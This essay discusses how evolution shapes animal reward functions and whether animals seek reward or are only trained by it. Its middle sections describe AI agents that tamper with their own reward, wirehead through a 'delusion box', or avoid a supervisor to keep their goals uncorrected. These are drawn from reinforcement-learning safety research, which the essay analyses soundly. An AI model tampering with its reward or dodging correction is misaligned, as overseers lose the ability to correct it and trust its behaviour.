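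Similar reasoning predicts which dangers an animal should fear without having to learn about them. Suppose a swamp is full of poisonous snakes, and each person who enters has a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite but otherwise notices nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous each time, but most people who try it will survive and never eat it again. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no such warning, and has about a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A fear that persists whatever the person believes is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

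Real fears of snakes may depend more on experience than this suggests. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reports that monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but readily acquire one after seeing another monkey react fearfully to a snake. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. Monkeys may therefore inherit a readiness to learn the fear, which would still protect them without their having to be bitten first.

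### How few offspring an animal has to learn from

An animal rewarded only for offspring would also have very little to learn from. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, models individuals that choose repeatedly between two options without knowing at first which is better. Each option brings varying amounts of food, and food leads to offspring. Robson argues that counting the offspring from each option would be unreliable because an individual has too few of them.

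Suppose a bird can nest in either of two woods. In the better wood, 60% of her foraging trips succeed and 60% of broods survive. In the worse wood, both figures are 40%. She tries each wood for one season. If she then returns to the wood where her brood survived, choosing at random if both broods survived or both died, she will pick the worse wood 40% of the time. If she instead makes 100 foraging trips in each wood and returns to the one where more of them succeeded, she will pick the worse wood only about 0.2% of the time.

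A bird that finds food rewarding would therefore usually have more offspring than a bird that finds only offspring rewarding. This works only because food leads to offspring, but the bird doesn't have to discover that link herself. Her ancestors who liked food left more young, so their experience in effect replaces the large sample she lacks. Robson compares utilities to the scores a chess program gives to the pieces left on the board. A programmer could calculate such scores from many complete games, and the program could then use them in a game it can't analyse to the end.

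Robson's argument works even for an animal that draws the right conclusions from everything it sees, so it doesn't depend on Samuelson and Swinkels's assumption of a single crude rule. The argument applies less well to people, who can also learn from what happened to other people's children.

### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson treat the puzzle as a problem of combining two sources of information. An animal's ancestors lived through many winters, and selection can fit its utility function to what those winters were usually like. The animal can see signs of what the coming winter will be like, but it has no direct access to its ancestors' experience. Rayo and Robson ask whether some inherited utility function would lead the animal to act as though it had both sources of information.

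They prove that, under certain conditions, one does, and that it has a simple form:

utility = offspring + a term that depends on the animal's actions

The animal maximises the expected value of this sum using only its own information. The resulting choice maximises expected offspring given both kinds of information.

Their simplest example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that a bird loses offspring in proportion to the square of the difference between x, the grams of fat it stores, and the amount that the winter demands. Past winters suggest that it will need 10 grams, while the signs it has seen this autumn suggest 16. If the evidence from past winters is twice as precise, the best estimate is the weighted average (2 × 10 + 16) / 3 = 12 grams. A bird that wanted only offspring, and knew only what it had seen for itself, would store 16. Now give the bird the utility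 function

offspring − 2(x − 10)²

The bird expects to need 16 grams, so it maximises −(x − 16)² − 2(x − 10)², plus a constant. This comes to −72 at 16 grams, −36 at 10 grams and −24 at 12 grams, which is the maximum. The same utility function works in other years. If the signs suggested it would need 7 grams, the bird would store 9, which is again the weighted average.

An observer would find that this bird dislikes being far from 10 grams, even apart from any effect on its offspring. The number 2 in the formula is the precision of the inherited evidence divided by the precision of the bird's own evidence. If the bird's own evidence were perfect, this ratio would be zero and the bird would want only offspring, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

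This utility function includes offspring, even though the aim is to explain why animals want other things. Samuelson and Swinkels's animal, too, gets utility from success as well as from eating. The number of offspring depends on what the animal does and on the state of the world, so, as Rayo and Robson note, one could write the same utility in terms of actions and circumstances alone. A bird with that version might respond to fat and cold without representing offspring in its brain.

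The proof requires, among other things, that doing more of one thing never makes another less worthwhile. Two foods that relieve the same hunger break this condition. A suitable utility function might still exist in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A more serious limitation is that Rayo and Robson do not show that rewards are better than the alternatives. In their model, an animal born with all its ancestors' information could do equally well by valuing offspring alone, and so could an automaton with a built-in response to every possible situation. They set both aside as unrealistic, and suggest that animals may have ended up with rewards by a harmless accident of history. The theorem explains how rewards could lead animals to maximise offspring, but to explain why selection would favour rewards over other mechanisms, we need a further claim about which kinds of brain need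 fewer resources to run or evolve more easily.

### Whether selection had such animals to choose from

*Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, by the philosopher Vromen, criticises claims of this kind that Robson made in several papers around 2001. Robson compared animals that act on utilities with animals whose genes directly specify which of any two options to choose. With 20 foods there are 190 possible pairs but only 20 utilities, so utilities seem to take less information to encode. Vromen sees no reason why an automatic response should work pair by pair, and he objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with animals that chose automatically.

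Vromen thinks that Robson overlooked another kind of animal, one with many specialised mechanisms like those Tooby and Cosmides describe. Each mechanism responds only to certain conditions, so the animal's behaviour can change with its circumstances even though it has no general ability to compare utilities. If our ancestors met the same problems repeatedly, such mechanisms could have been faster and less prone to error than general comparison. Robson concentrates on new problems, for which a general method has the advantage. Who is right therefore depends partly on how often our ancestors faced new problems, and we can't learn that from Robson's models.

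Vromen also objects that Robson assumes much of what he wants to explain. Robson holds that preferences evolved before rationality, yet the individuals in his two-option model keep a running total of the difference between the payoffs and settle on the better option once the difference is large enough. Vromen doubts that our early ancestors could have done this. He suggests a simpler rule of repeating an option after a satisfying result and switching after a disappointing one. An animal with that rule might keep switching for ever, and its utilities would not be enough to make it choose well.

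As some evidence for this, Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food in the short run to find out which source was better, and they came within 5% of the theoretical maximum payoff. Great tits are not our ancestors, but the result shows that an animal can handle such a problem without anything like human reasoning.

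Rayo and Robson's later theorem doesn't answer Vromen's point about specialised mechanisms, because neither of the alternatives they reject is an animal with such mechanisms.

### Searching for the best reward function

Simulations can't tell us which animals our ancestors competed with. They do let researchers give the same learner many different rewards and see which one leads to the highest fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a mathematical problem. Take a learning program, a range of environments in which it might live, and a measure of fitness F. The optimal reward function is the r that maximises

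E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of a lifetime in which the learner uses r, and the average is over environments and chance events within each. The learner tries to maximise r and does not use F.

One of the candidates for r is fitness itself, so by definition the optimal reward function can't do worse than a reward for fitness. The experiments were needed to find out how much better it could do and what it would reward.

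In the first experiment, the learner lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. When the learner opened a closed box, the food inside escaped unless the learner ate it at the next step. Fitness was the amount of food eaten. The boxes stayed in the same places throughout a learner's life, but those places differed between learners. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions that depended on whether the learner was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

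The best of these reward functions rewarded eating, but it also favoured opening boxes. A hungry learner received a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when it had just opened a box, and a slightly negative reward at other times. Learners with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, which brought them more food. Learners with the best function that rewarded only eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed and they could open it again.

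In another version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so a learner couldn't gain any fitness in that period. The best reward function again made a hungry learner prefer opening boxes to doing other things, so it spent its early life playing with them. By the time food appeared, it knew the way to both boxes. Some other reward functions led to even more play but left learners too little time to eat.

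These results suggest a division of labour between selection and learning. Every learner needed to open boxes, so selection could build that into the reward function. The location of the boxes differed from one life to the next, so each learner had to discover it for itself.

The second experiment produced a much larger difference. A simulated bird lived on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. Its learning method also had no memory of which corridors the bird had just checked, so the bird came to expect food where it had eaten before.

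With a reward only for eating, the bird usually got stuck, and it ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. Singh and colleagues then added a bonus for taking an action that the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there, so it was 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The best reward function gave this bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. A bird with that reward function ate an average of 408.7 worms.

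So a reward that matched fitness exactly led to far less fitness than a reward mostly for something else. Much as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the extra reward made up for a weakness in the learner. A bird that remembered which corridors it had visited would have needed the bonus less. Singh and colleagues say that even in the box experiment, a simple reward for fitness would have been enough for a learner with unlimited time in an unchanging world. Two species with the same way of life but different abilities to learn should therefore find different things rewarding.

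Neither experiment tested whether a reward for offspring would do worse than a reward for food. Both measured fitness by the number of meals, so they compared rewarding food alone with rewarding food together with something else. Singh and colleagues point out that they could have used births instead of meals. Another limitation is that they chose the bonus for novelty because they expected it to help, whereas selection has to work with whatever variation arises.

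Real animals do seem to find exploration rewarding in its own right. Singh and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and crossed an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The appeal of exploring did not fade, whereas a learned association between exploring and food would have faded unless food kept following. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it is useful. We would expect this if selection had favoured a direct reward for exploring.

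### Letting the rewards evolve

Singh and colleagues scored each reward function and chose the best one themselves. In nature, a reward function spreads only if the animals that have it survive and breed. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which reward functions spread this way. Their agents move around a walled space, gaining energy from food and losing it over time and through movement. Agents with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to produce a child. Each child inherits two numbers from its single parent, with random changes. These numbers set how rewarding it finds food and how rewarding it finds movement. Over its lifetime, the child learns to get as much reward as it can.

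The numbers started out random, and agents evolved to find food rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya expected movement to become slightly unpleasant, like fatigue, because that would save energy. This happened in some cases, but in others agents evolved a strong liking for movement. This surprised them because an agent that enjoys moving can be too active to forage efficiently. Perhaps a restless agent finds food more often before it has learned where to look, as Singh and colleagues' bird did with its bonus for novelty, but this is only a guess.

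Conditions also affected how closely rewards followed the agents' needs. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents could do well with almost any reward function. In other versions, some of the food provided only a fifth of the normal energy, or was poisonous and reduced the energy of agents that ate it. The rewards for these foods were less stable than the reward for normal food. If the same is true of animals, selection will have shaped some of their rewards closely and left others largely to chance. We can't assume that everything an animal enjoys once helped its ancestors to breed.

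Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, instead made reward coincide with fitness from the start. In their method, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward (EvER), agents carry genes, and the reward is always in line with how well those genes survive and reproduce. This reward also leads agents to cooperate more closely with those that share more of their genes. In two simple environments, EvER produced agents that were better at surviving and passing on their genes than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm.

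In EvER, the simulation supplies the reward for offspring from outside, using information that an animal's brain doesn't have, so EvER doesn't prove that such a reward would work in animals. Abrantes and colleagues say that the reward is possible only in a simulation, and they don't claim that it is the best one for producing fit agents. They call a reward aligned with fitness if maximising it would maximise fitness, but a limited learner may never get near the maximum. In the worm experiment, the reward for eating was aligned in this sense, but the bird that had it ate about one worm in its life.

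Abrantes and colleagues add that evolved rewards in nature may never stabilise. As other animals learn and evolve, the behaviour that leads to offspring changes, and so does the best reward function. A reward could therefore lag behind what fitness requires even if the climate and food supply stayed the same.

Kanagawa and Doya, like Singh and colleagues, built agents that learn from reward, then varied only what the agents found rewarding. Selection in these simulations could never have replaced reward with something else, so the results can't resolve Vromen's complaint about the missing alternative. In an earlier design, which Ackley and Littman introduced in 1991, selection could shape more of the agent. As Abrantes and colleagues describe it, each agent has two neural networks, and evolution determines how both are set up at birth. One network chooses actions and changes as the agent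 learns. The other stays fixed for life and guides this learning by evaluating how well the agent is doing.

Evolution can improve such an agent by giving it better responses at birth, as when a newborn gazelle flees the first lion it sees, or by giving it a better standard for learning new responses. Selection has probably given most animals with brains some of both.

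## Whether animals seek reward or are only trained by it

A dog that sits for a biscuit wants the biscuit. It may also seek the reward that the biscuit will produce in its brain, or that reward may only train it, making it more likely to sit next time. Reward that only trains an animal strengthens desires and habits directed at other things, such as food, mates and young. Either kind of dog will usually collect a lot of reward, so we can't tell them apart by watching them eat.

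Whether animals seek reward or are only trained by it is the first question on which the four views disagree. The reward view, taken literally, requires that animals seek reward. The third view can accept that reward trains animals. The joined view is compatible with both answers, but the two answers lead to different predictions about what an animal will do when it can get reward without the food or the young.

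### Three rats and one device

Suppose a mother rat finds a device that would give her the greatest possible reward at every moment for the rest of her life. While attached to it, she would ignore her pups, and they would die. Suppose also that she knows all this before she touches it.

If she predicts her own reward signal and picks whichever future has the most of it, she will attach herself to the device. Suppose the device gives her the greatest possible reward, 1 unit per moment, her ordinary life gives her 0.6 on average, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Her total discounted reward is then 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 with the device and 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 in her ordinary life. The death of her pups matters to her only through the reward she would have got from them, which the 6 already includes.

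A second rat judges each future by what she wants now, which is live pups, food and warmth. She refuses the device because her pups would die, even if she correctly predicts that it would leave her with no regrets.

A third rat repeats whatever reward has strengthened in similar situations, without comparing futures. Since she has never used the device, she walks past it. Her trouble starts if she presses its switch by accident. If she begins with a 1% chance of pressing it each time she passes, and each press gives a short sample that raises this chance halfway to 100%, the chance is 50.5% after one press, about 75% after two and about 88% after three. She ends up much like the first rat, though she never aimed at reward.

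The first and third rats therefore differ most clearly before they have tried the device. They are hard to tell apart in a laboratory because experimenters cannot explain to a rat what a switch will do.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a formal version of the device. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a rule d, which turns the observation oₑ sent by the world into the observation o that the agent receives:

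o = d(oₑ)

A reinforcement-learning agent's observations include its reward, so it can choose a rule that sets the reward to its maximum of 1, whatever happens outside.

The agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P per step, since it brings a reward of 1 if the box is real and at worst nothing if it isn't. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect ordinary life if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

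P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ at 0.6, as for the rat, it will do so by the time it is about 71% sure. It would normally start sooner, because the calculation uses the worst case for the box and the best case for the alternative. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, points out that arguments like this one are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. Still, the conclusion for a reward-maximising agent is hardly in doubt.

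More surprisingly, an agent with a goal also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal by what it observes. If a rat's goal were to see and smell a full nest, a box that supplied those sensations could satisfy it. An agent that tries to predict its inputs also uses the box, to make them predictable. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use, since it would learn very little from observations it had written itself.

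So the second rat will refuse the box only if her aim concerns the pups themselves. Hibbard proposes defining an agent's aims over its model of the world instead of its observations. A rat with such aims who remembers that a pup is outside the nest can still count it as missing while the box shows her a full nest. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that this requires an accurate model, but that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself.

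Ring and Orseau compare their reward-maximising agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. If the world can also damage the agent, then under some further conditions the agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because its reward lasts only as long as it does. A rat like this would fix her reward at the maximum and then devote herself to eating and avoiding cats. An animal that neglected to eat because it had a device for setting its own reward would not be maximising reward over a long life, unless it discounted the future very steeply.

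### Whose aims count when aims can change

A device or drug may also change what the animal wants later. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compares three agents whose goals can change. She offers each the Simpleton Gambit, which she takes from Orseau and Ring. An agent that accepts it gets the greatest possible utility forever, but becomes a simpleton that always performs the same action.

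Heinisch's Agent 2 adds up the utility it will have at each moment, measured by the goals it will have at that moment. Suppose accepting the gambit lowers its utility by 0.5 this season, by its present goals, and raises its utility in each later season from 0.7 to 1. The agent refuses if it has one later season to live, because it would gain only 0.3, and accepts if it has two, because it would gain 0.6. Heinisch thinks people are rather like this, since they sometimes choose bliss over the power to achieve more, especially if they had little chance of achieving much anyway. Agent 3 considers only how satisfied it will be at the end, by the goals it will have then, so it always accepts.

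Agent 1 judges by its present goals, like the second rat, but it acts as though it will keep pursuing them whatever it does now. It therefore overlooks most of what is wrong with the gambit. A rat who reasoned this way would expect to keep fetching her pups after becoming a simpleton, so she would have no strong reason to refuse.

A reader replying to Heinisch described a fourth agent, which judges by its present goals but foresees that it will later act on different ones. Another reader, discussing such agents, suggested a game in which the agent chooses A or B twice. By its original goals, AA is worth 10, BB is worth 1, BA is worth 0 and AB is worth −1. But its goals will change between the two choices, so after choosing A it will want to choose B. Agent 1 begins with A, expecting to choose A again, and ends up with −1. The fourth agent begins with B, knowing it will choose B again, and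 gets 1.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves similar results about agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that scores each future by the goals it will have at the time does best by adopting a goal that any outcome would satisfy perfectly. An agent that ignores how a new goal would affect its behaviour has no preference between rewriting its goal and keeping it. An agent that scores futures by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would affect its behaviour makes only harmless changes. The proofs assume that the agents already know what each change would do.

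So to refuse the device reliably, the second rat must care about her pups and also be able to predict how it would change her. She might lack that ability, and then she could care only about her pups and still use the device and be changed by it.

Too much foresight would also have drawbacks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that is meant to gather diamonds but is at first rewarded for gathering rocks. If it passes a supervisor, the supervisor corrects its reward. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes its own settings so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds. An agent that protects its present aims avoids the supervisor and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that judges its actions by its present aims, but ignores the chance that those aims will change, passes the supervisor,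 accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

Animals face a similar problem when their desires change as they grow up. Suppose a young female dislikes pups but would come to like them on giving birth. If she foresaw this change and wanted to keep her present tastes, she might avoid mating. Selection is unlikely to favour that, so an animal whose desires need to change with age may be better off not thinking about the change.

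### Turner's argument that reward only trains

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that learning from reward does not generally produce a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker, in his sense, is an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A rat would be a reward-seeker if she reliably preferred reward without pups to pups without reward.

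Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever led the learner to it. When the rat reaches a pup, that includes noticing its cry, turning towards it and feeling an urge to pick it up, all of which are about the pup. Few of the thoughts that lead a person to eat pizza are about reward either. Turner's examples include the thoughts that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see friends. Reward can strengthen only what the learner already thinks, feels or does, so on his account it produces a rat that wants pups and a person who wants pizza and company.

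By the time an animal is clever enough to find out about reward, it already has other aims, and it will use them to decide whether to pursue reward for its own sake. If it cares about its young, it will see that becoming a reward-seeker would lead it to neglect them. This is the second rat's reasoning, and Turner thinks it explains why people don't usually wirehead.

Turner argues that learning need not produce animals that seek reward, even though it favours whatever gets the most reward, because it favours seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly. If an animal gets reward only on reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object around, learning favours seeking the place and seeking red things as much as seeking reward. He adds that selection for fitness did not produce animals that pursue fitness, so favouring a quantity is not enough to make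 it a goal.

Theorems also guarantee that certain learning methods will eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. One such method passes value backwards, much as temporal-difference learning does. If a drug worth 1,000 units lies twenty steps away and γ is 0.9, it adds about 122 units to the value of setting out, which could easily exceed the value of anything nearer. The learner would therefore travel to the drug. But the guarantee holds only if the learner has tried, or otherwise knows about, every relevant action, and an animal that tried everything would soon die.

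The weakest premise is that animals' thoughts are rarely about reward. Turner accepts that if a person eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, that thought will be strengthened. But he asks why a learner should think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. One answer is that reward is common to many situations, while the colour of the walls varies. Food, warmth and pups would all strengthen an expectation of feeling good, but only pups would strengthen the urge to fetch pups. Turner partly concedes this, saying that a wide variety of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but he notes that such variety would favour wanting the rewarded activities just as much.

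A second objection concerns animals that plan. In a note added in 2023, Turner says his essay is about "model-free" learners, which adjust their tendencies to act without using a model of the world. A planner can act on a thought before reward has strengthened it. If it can predict its own reward signal and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, it will go to the device as soon as it understands what the device does.

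But a rat imagining a future could either predict the reward she would receive in it or react to it as she would react now, with alarm at the thought of dead pups. Both methods lead to the same choices about food and pups in an ordinary nest, so experience there would not teach her to use one over the other. They lead to different choices about the device. So Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking in animals that plan, but we can't infer reward-seeking from planning either.

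Human motives seem to be mixed. Turner thinks that some people value reward for its own sake, although he expects this to be a secondary motive for most. He also guesses, in a footnote, that unless they were very hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat it without enjoying it. If he is right, people eat pizza largely for the experience. Hibbard reports that he avoids methamphetamine because it would stop him caring about his health and his wife. His reasoning resembles the second rat's, but someone who cared only about reward would also avoid the drug if he expected addiction to make him miserable.

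### Caring for the young or for the pleasure of it

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson approach the question through parental care. They compare a parent who wants her child to do well with a parent who wants only her own pleasure and helps the child because she believes its doing well will please her. According to the London Review of Books' review of the book, defenders of the second view of motivation say that people who seem to act for others are really after the "inner glow" of doing good.

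Selection acts on what the two parents do, so Sober and Wilson ask which of them would help more reliably. Both have to notice that the child is in trouble. The pleasure-seeking parent must also believe that helping will make her feel better, and this extra step can fail. Suppose each parent notices trouble 95% of the time, and the extra step works 90% of the time. The pleasure-seeker then helps on about 86 of 100 occasions, while the other parent helps on 95. The pleasure-seeker might also find an easier way to feel better, such as moving out of earshot.

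Sober and Wilson accept that a parent could help her child both for pleasure and out of concern for the child. If one motive failed, the other could still lead her to help. If each motive alone would lead her to help 90% of the time once she had noticed that the child needed it, and the two failed independently, at least one would work 99% of the time. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection is unlikely to have given people purely selfish motives.

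Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, rejects Sober and Wilson's arguments. According to *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, a reassessment by Schulz, Stich finds three of the four unconvincing in their own terms. The fourth looks plausible at first, but it treats the parent's belief that helping will please her as an ordinary belief, which she could lose through bad luck or bad reasoning. Minds also contain "sub-doxastic" states, which guide behaviour much as beliefs do but are largely cut off from other thoughts. If selection built the link between helping and pleasure into such a state, no experience would weaken it. The pleasure-seeking parent's extra step would then work nearly every time, making her almost as reliable as the altruistic parent.

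Egoistic minds can evolve to produce the same helping behaviour as altruistic ones, which Schulz calls an impasse in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*. He tries to resolve it by comparing how much thinking each kind of mind has to do. A parent who wants pleasure must work out how each option would affect her own feelings, while a parent who wants the child to be safe can skip that step and save time and attention. This seems an advantage, but a simple reflex would save even more, so efficiency alone doesn't favour caring about the child over helping by reflex.

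Piccinini and Schulz argue in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* that a desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive if it is so reliably useful from one generation to the next that nobody needs to learn it. Care for one's own young is a good candidate, since in every generation they carry their parents' genes. Stich has since questioned whether human altruism has an evolutionary explanation in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2016), which focuses on the norms people acquire from their culture. Even if such norms explain human altruism, they are unlikely to explain why rats fetch their pups.

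The reliability argument seems a good reason to expect some desires directed at the young, but Stich is right that it doesn't rule out a well-designed parent who seeks only pleasure. Such a parent would be very vulnerable to the device, which offers the pleasure without the child. But if her ancestors never met anything like it, selection could not have acted against that weakness.

### When the expected reward never arrives

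Even an animal that does seek reward may not get what it expects. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather, but the psychologists Schkade and Kahneman found in 1998 that people who live there are no happier than others. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that selection might favour this kind of mistake. They distinguish decision utility, which drives a choice, from experienced utility, which follows it.

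Their model has two constraints. Utility depends on physical processes in the brain, so it has upper and lower limits. And animals can't reliably distinguish two options if their utilities are very close. An animal will therefore choose better if its utility rises steeply over the range of outcomes it is likely to face.

A hypothetical bird lives for two seasons. Its total fitness will lie between 0 and 10 if the first season goes badly and between 10 and 20 if it goes well. Its utility must lie between 0 and 1, and it can't detect a difference in utility smaller than 0.08. If one scale covers the whole range from 0 to 20, each unit of fitness adds 0.05 to utility, so in the second season the bird will overlook improvements of one unit. But if the scale resets after the first season to cover only the ten units that are still possible, each unit adds 0.1, and the bird will notice these improvements.

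The reset creates a problem if the bird can foresee it. A typical total is 5 after a bad first season and 15 after a good one, but both now give a utility of 0.5, so the bird would have no reason to try for a good first season. Selection should therefore favour a bird that uses the full scale during the first season, valuing a total of 5 at 0.25 and a total of 15 at 0.75. This bird works hard for a good season even though its utility after the reset will typically be 0.5 either way.

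If animals are built like this, we can't learn what drives their choices from how much they enjoy the results, much as we can't assume that wanting matches liking. The model doesn't settle whether they seek reward, because Robson and Samuelson leave open whether anticipated utility is itself a sensation or only a calculation about later sensations. The bird could be seeking a reward it overestimates, or it could just want a good territory.

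The illusion should also persist more easily for rare choices than for common ones. A rat that expects a reward of 0.75 from a food and receives 0.5 will have a negative prediction error at every meal, and should soon expect less. Most people who move to California do so only once, so they have little chance to correct their expectations in this way.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a human version of the device in 1974. His experience machine could give you any experiences you liked, and you would believe they were real while connected. Nozick thought that people would refuse to connect for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84% of the students given this scenario refused.

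If people sought only the best experiences, they should have accepted. But people tend to prefer what they already have, and accepting would have meant giving up their whole life. Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying connected and returning to their real life. When he told them nothing about that life, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% when he said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and half when he said that they were really rich artists living in Monaco.

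An attachment to the familiar explains both results better than a concern only for reality or only for the quality of experience. Hardly anyone in any group would have stayed if contact with reality outweighed everything else, and far more than half should have left for Monaco if only the quality of experience mattered. The same attachment probably accounts for some of the refusals in Nozick's version too.

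The refusals are therefore weak evidence that people have aims beyond their own experience. The machine was also imaginary, and some students may have doubted that it would work or worried about their families. Worrying about their families would itself show an aim beyond their own experience, unless they feared their own distress. It is harder to explain the 13% who chose prison as seeking good experiences, since they gave up a life that was pleasant and the only one they knew.

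## What animals do when reward and offspring come apart

In ordinary life, the action that brings an animal the most reward usually also adds the most to its expected offspring, so experimenters need artificial choices to find out which one it maximises. They can give a rat a lever that stimulates her brain, or offer her pups in one place and cocaine in another. Suppose that fetching her pups brings a mother rat 8 units of reward and adds 0.5 to the number of offspring she can expect to raise. Eating brings 5 units and adds 0.2, and wandering about brings 1 unit and adds nothing. Whichever quantity she maximises, she will fetch the pups and then eat once they are in the nest, so we could watch her for months without learning which it is. But if we add a lever that brings 9 units of reward and lowers her expected offspring by 0.3, she will press it if she maximises reward and ignore it if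 she maximises offspring.

The test works only if someone has measured the reward separately from the animal's choices. Neither description would fit if she did something that brought both less reward and fewer offspring than another action open to her.

### Levers connected to the brain

The psychologist James Olds first noticed the effect of brain stimulation when a rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a quarter-second burst of current through an electrode in its brain (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours, and almost stopped when the experimenters turned off the current.

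The effect depended on where the electrode was. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36, avoided stimulation at 11 and showed neither response at the other 29. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour. But a rat alone in a box with one lever has little else to do, so its rate of pressing doesn't show what it would give up for the current.

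Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats one lever for food and another for rewarding brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during a short daily session. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, spent so much of the session stimulating themselves that they ate too little to survive.

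A rat that starves itself is not maximising offspring, and it may not be maximising reward either. Suppose a rat gets 60 units of reward a day if it spends all its time on stimulation, but starves after ten days. If it stops to eat, it gets 45 units a day for a normal life of about two years. It would collect 600 units by starving and more than 30,000 by eating. Starving is the better choice only if the rat discounts future reward by more than about 13% a day. Rats may discount that steeply, or they may not know that the rewards will end, since a rat can't learn from experience that starving will kill it. Either way, these rats seem to have pursued reward over minutes or hours rather than over a lifetime.

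The short session also mattered. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported in 1964 that rats with food and stimulation available around the clock stimulated themselves a great deal but still ate, slept and kept up their weight, even over several weeks.

There is much less evidence about mothers. Later writers often cite a brief 1970 conference paper by Theo Sonderegger for the claim that mother rats abandon their pups for stimulation. We can't rely on this result until someone repeats the experiment with more time and better alternatives, since both strongly affected whether rats ate.

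### Whether stimulation creates the desire for more

A rat might press the lever because the last burst of current made it want another. Rats run faster towards a lever that delivers stimulation if they have just received a few free bursts, and this effect soon fades. That would help explain why they press so persistently while the lever delivers current and give up so quickly when it stops. If so, the experimenter has produced a compulsion, and the pressing is poor evidence of what rats pursue without an electrode.

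Other results connect the current with ordinary rewards. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate through the same electrode, and going without food often increased this self-stimulation. Shizgal and Conover's rats traded stimulation against sugar in an orderly way, so they also seem to have treated the current as one reward among others. It is still odd that a rat works for a current that makes it eat, since rats don't normally work to become hungry. The current may increase wanting without providing anything the rat likes.

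People can describe what brain stimulation feels like. In 1963 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two patients who carried devices with buttons that each stimulated a different part of the brain. One, a man with narcolepsy, favoured a button for the septal area and said that it felt good, as if he were approaching an orgasm. The other, a man with epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. It made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing to try to reach it. From the number of presses alone, Heath would have concluded that this button gave the man the most pleasure.

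A third patient pressed as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when Heath's team took the device away. They were treating him in a notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation, and he may have told the doctors what they hoped to hear.

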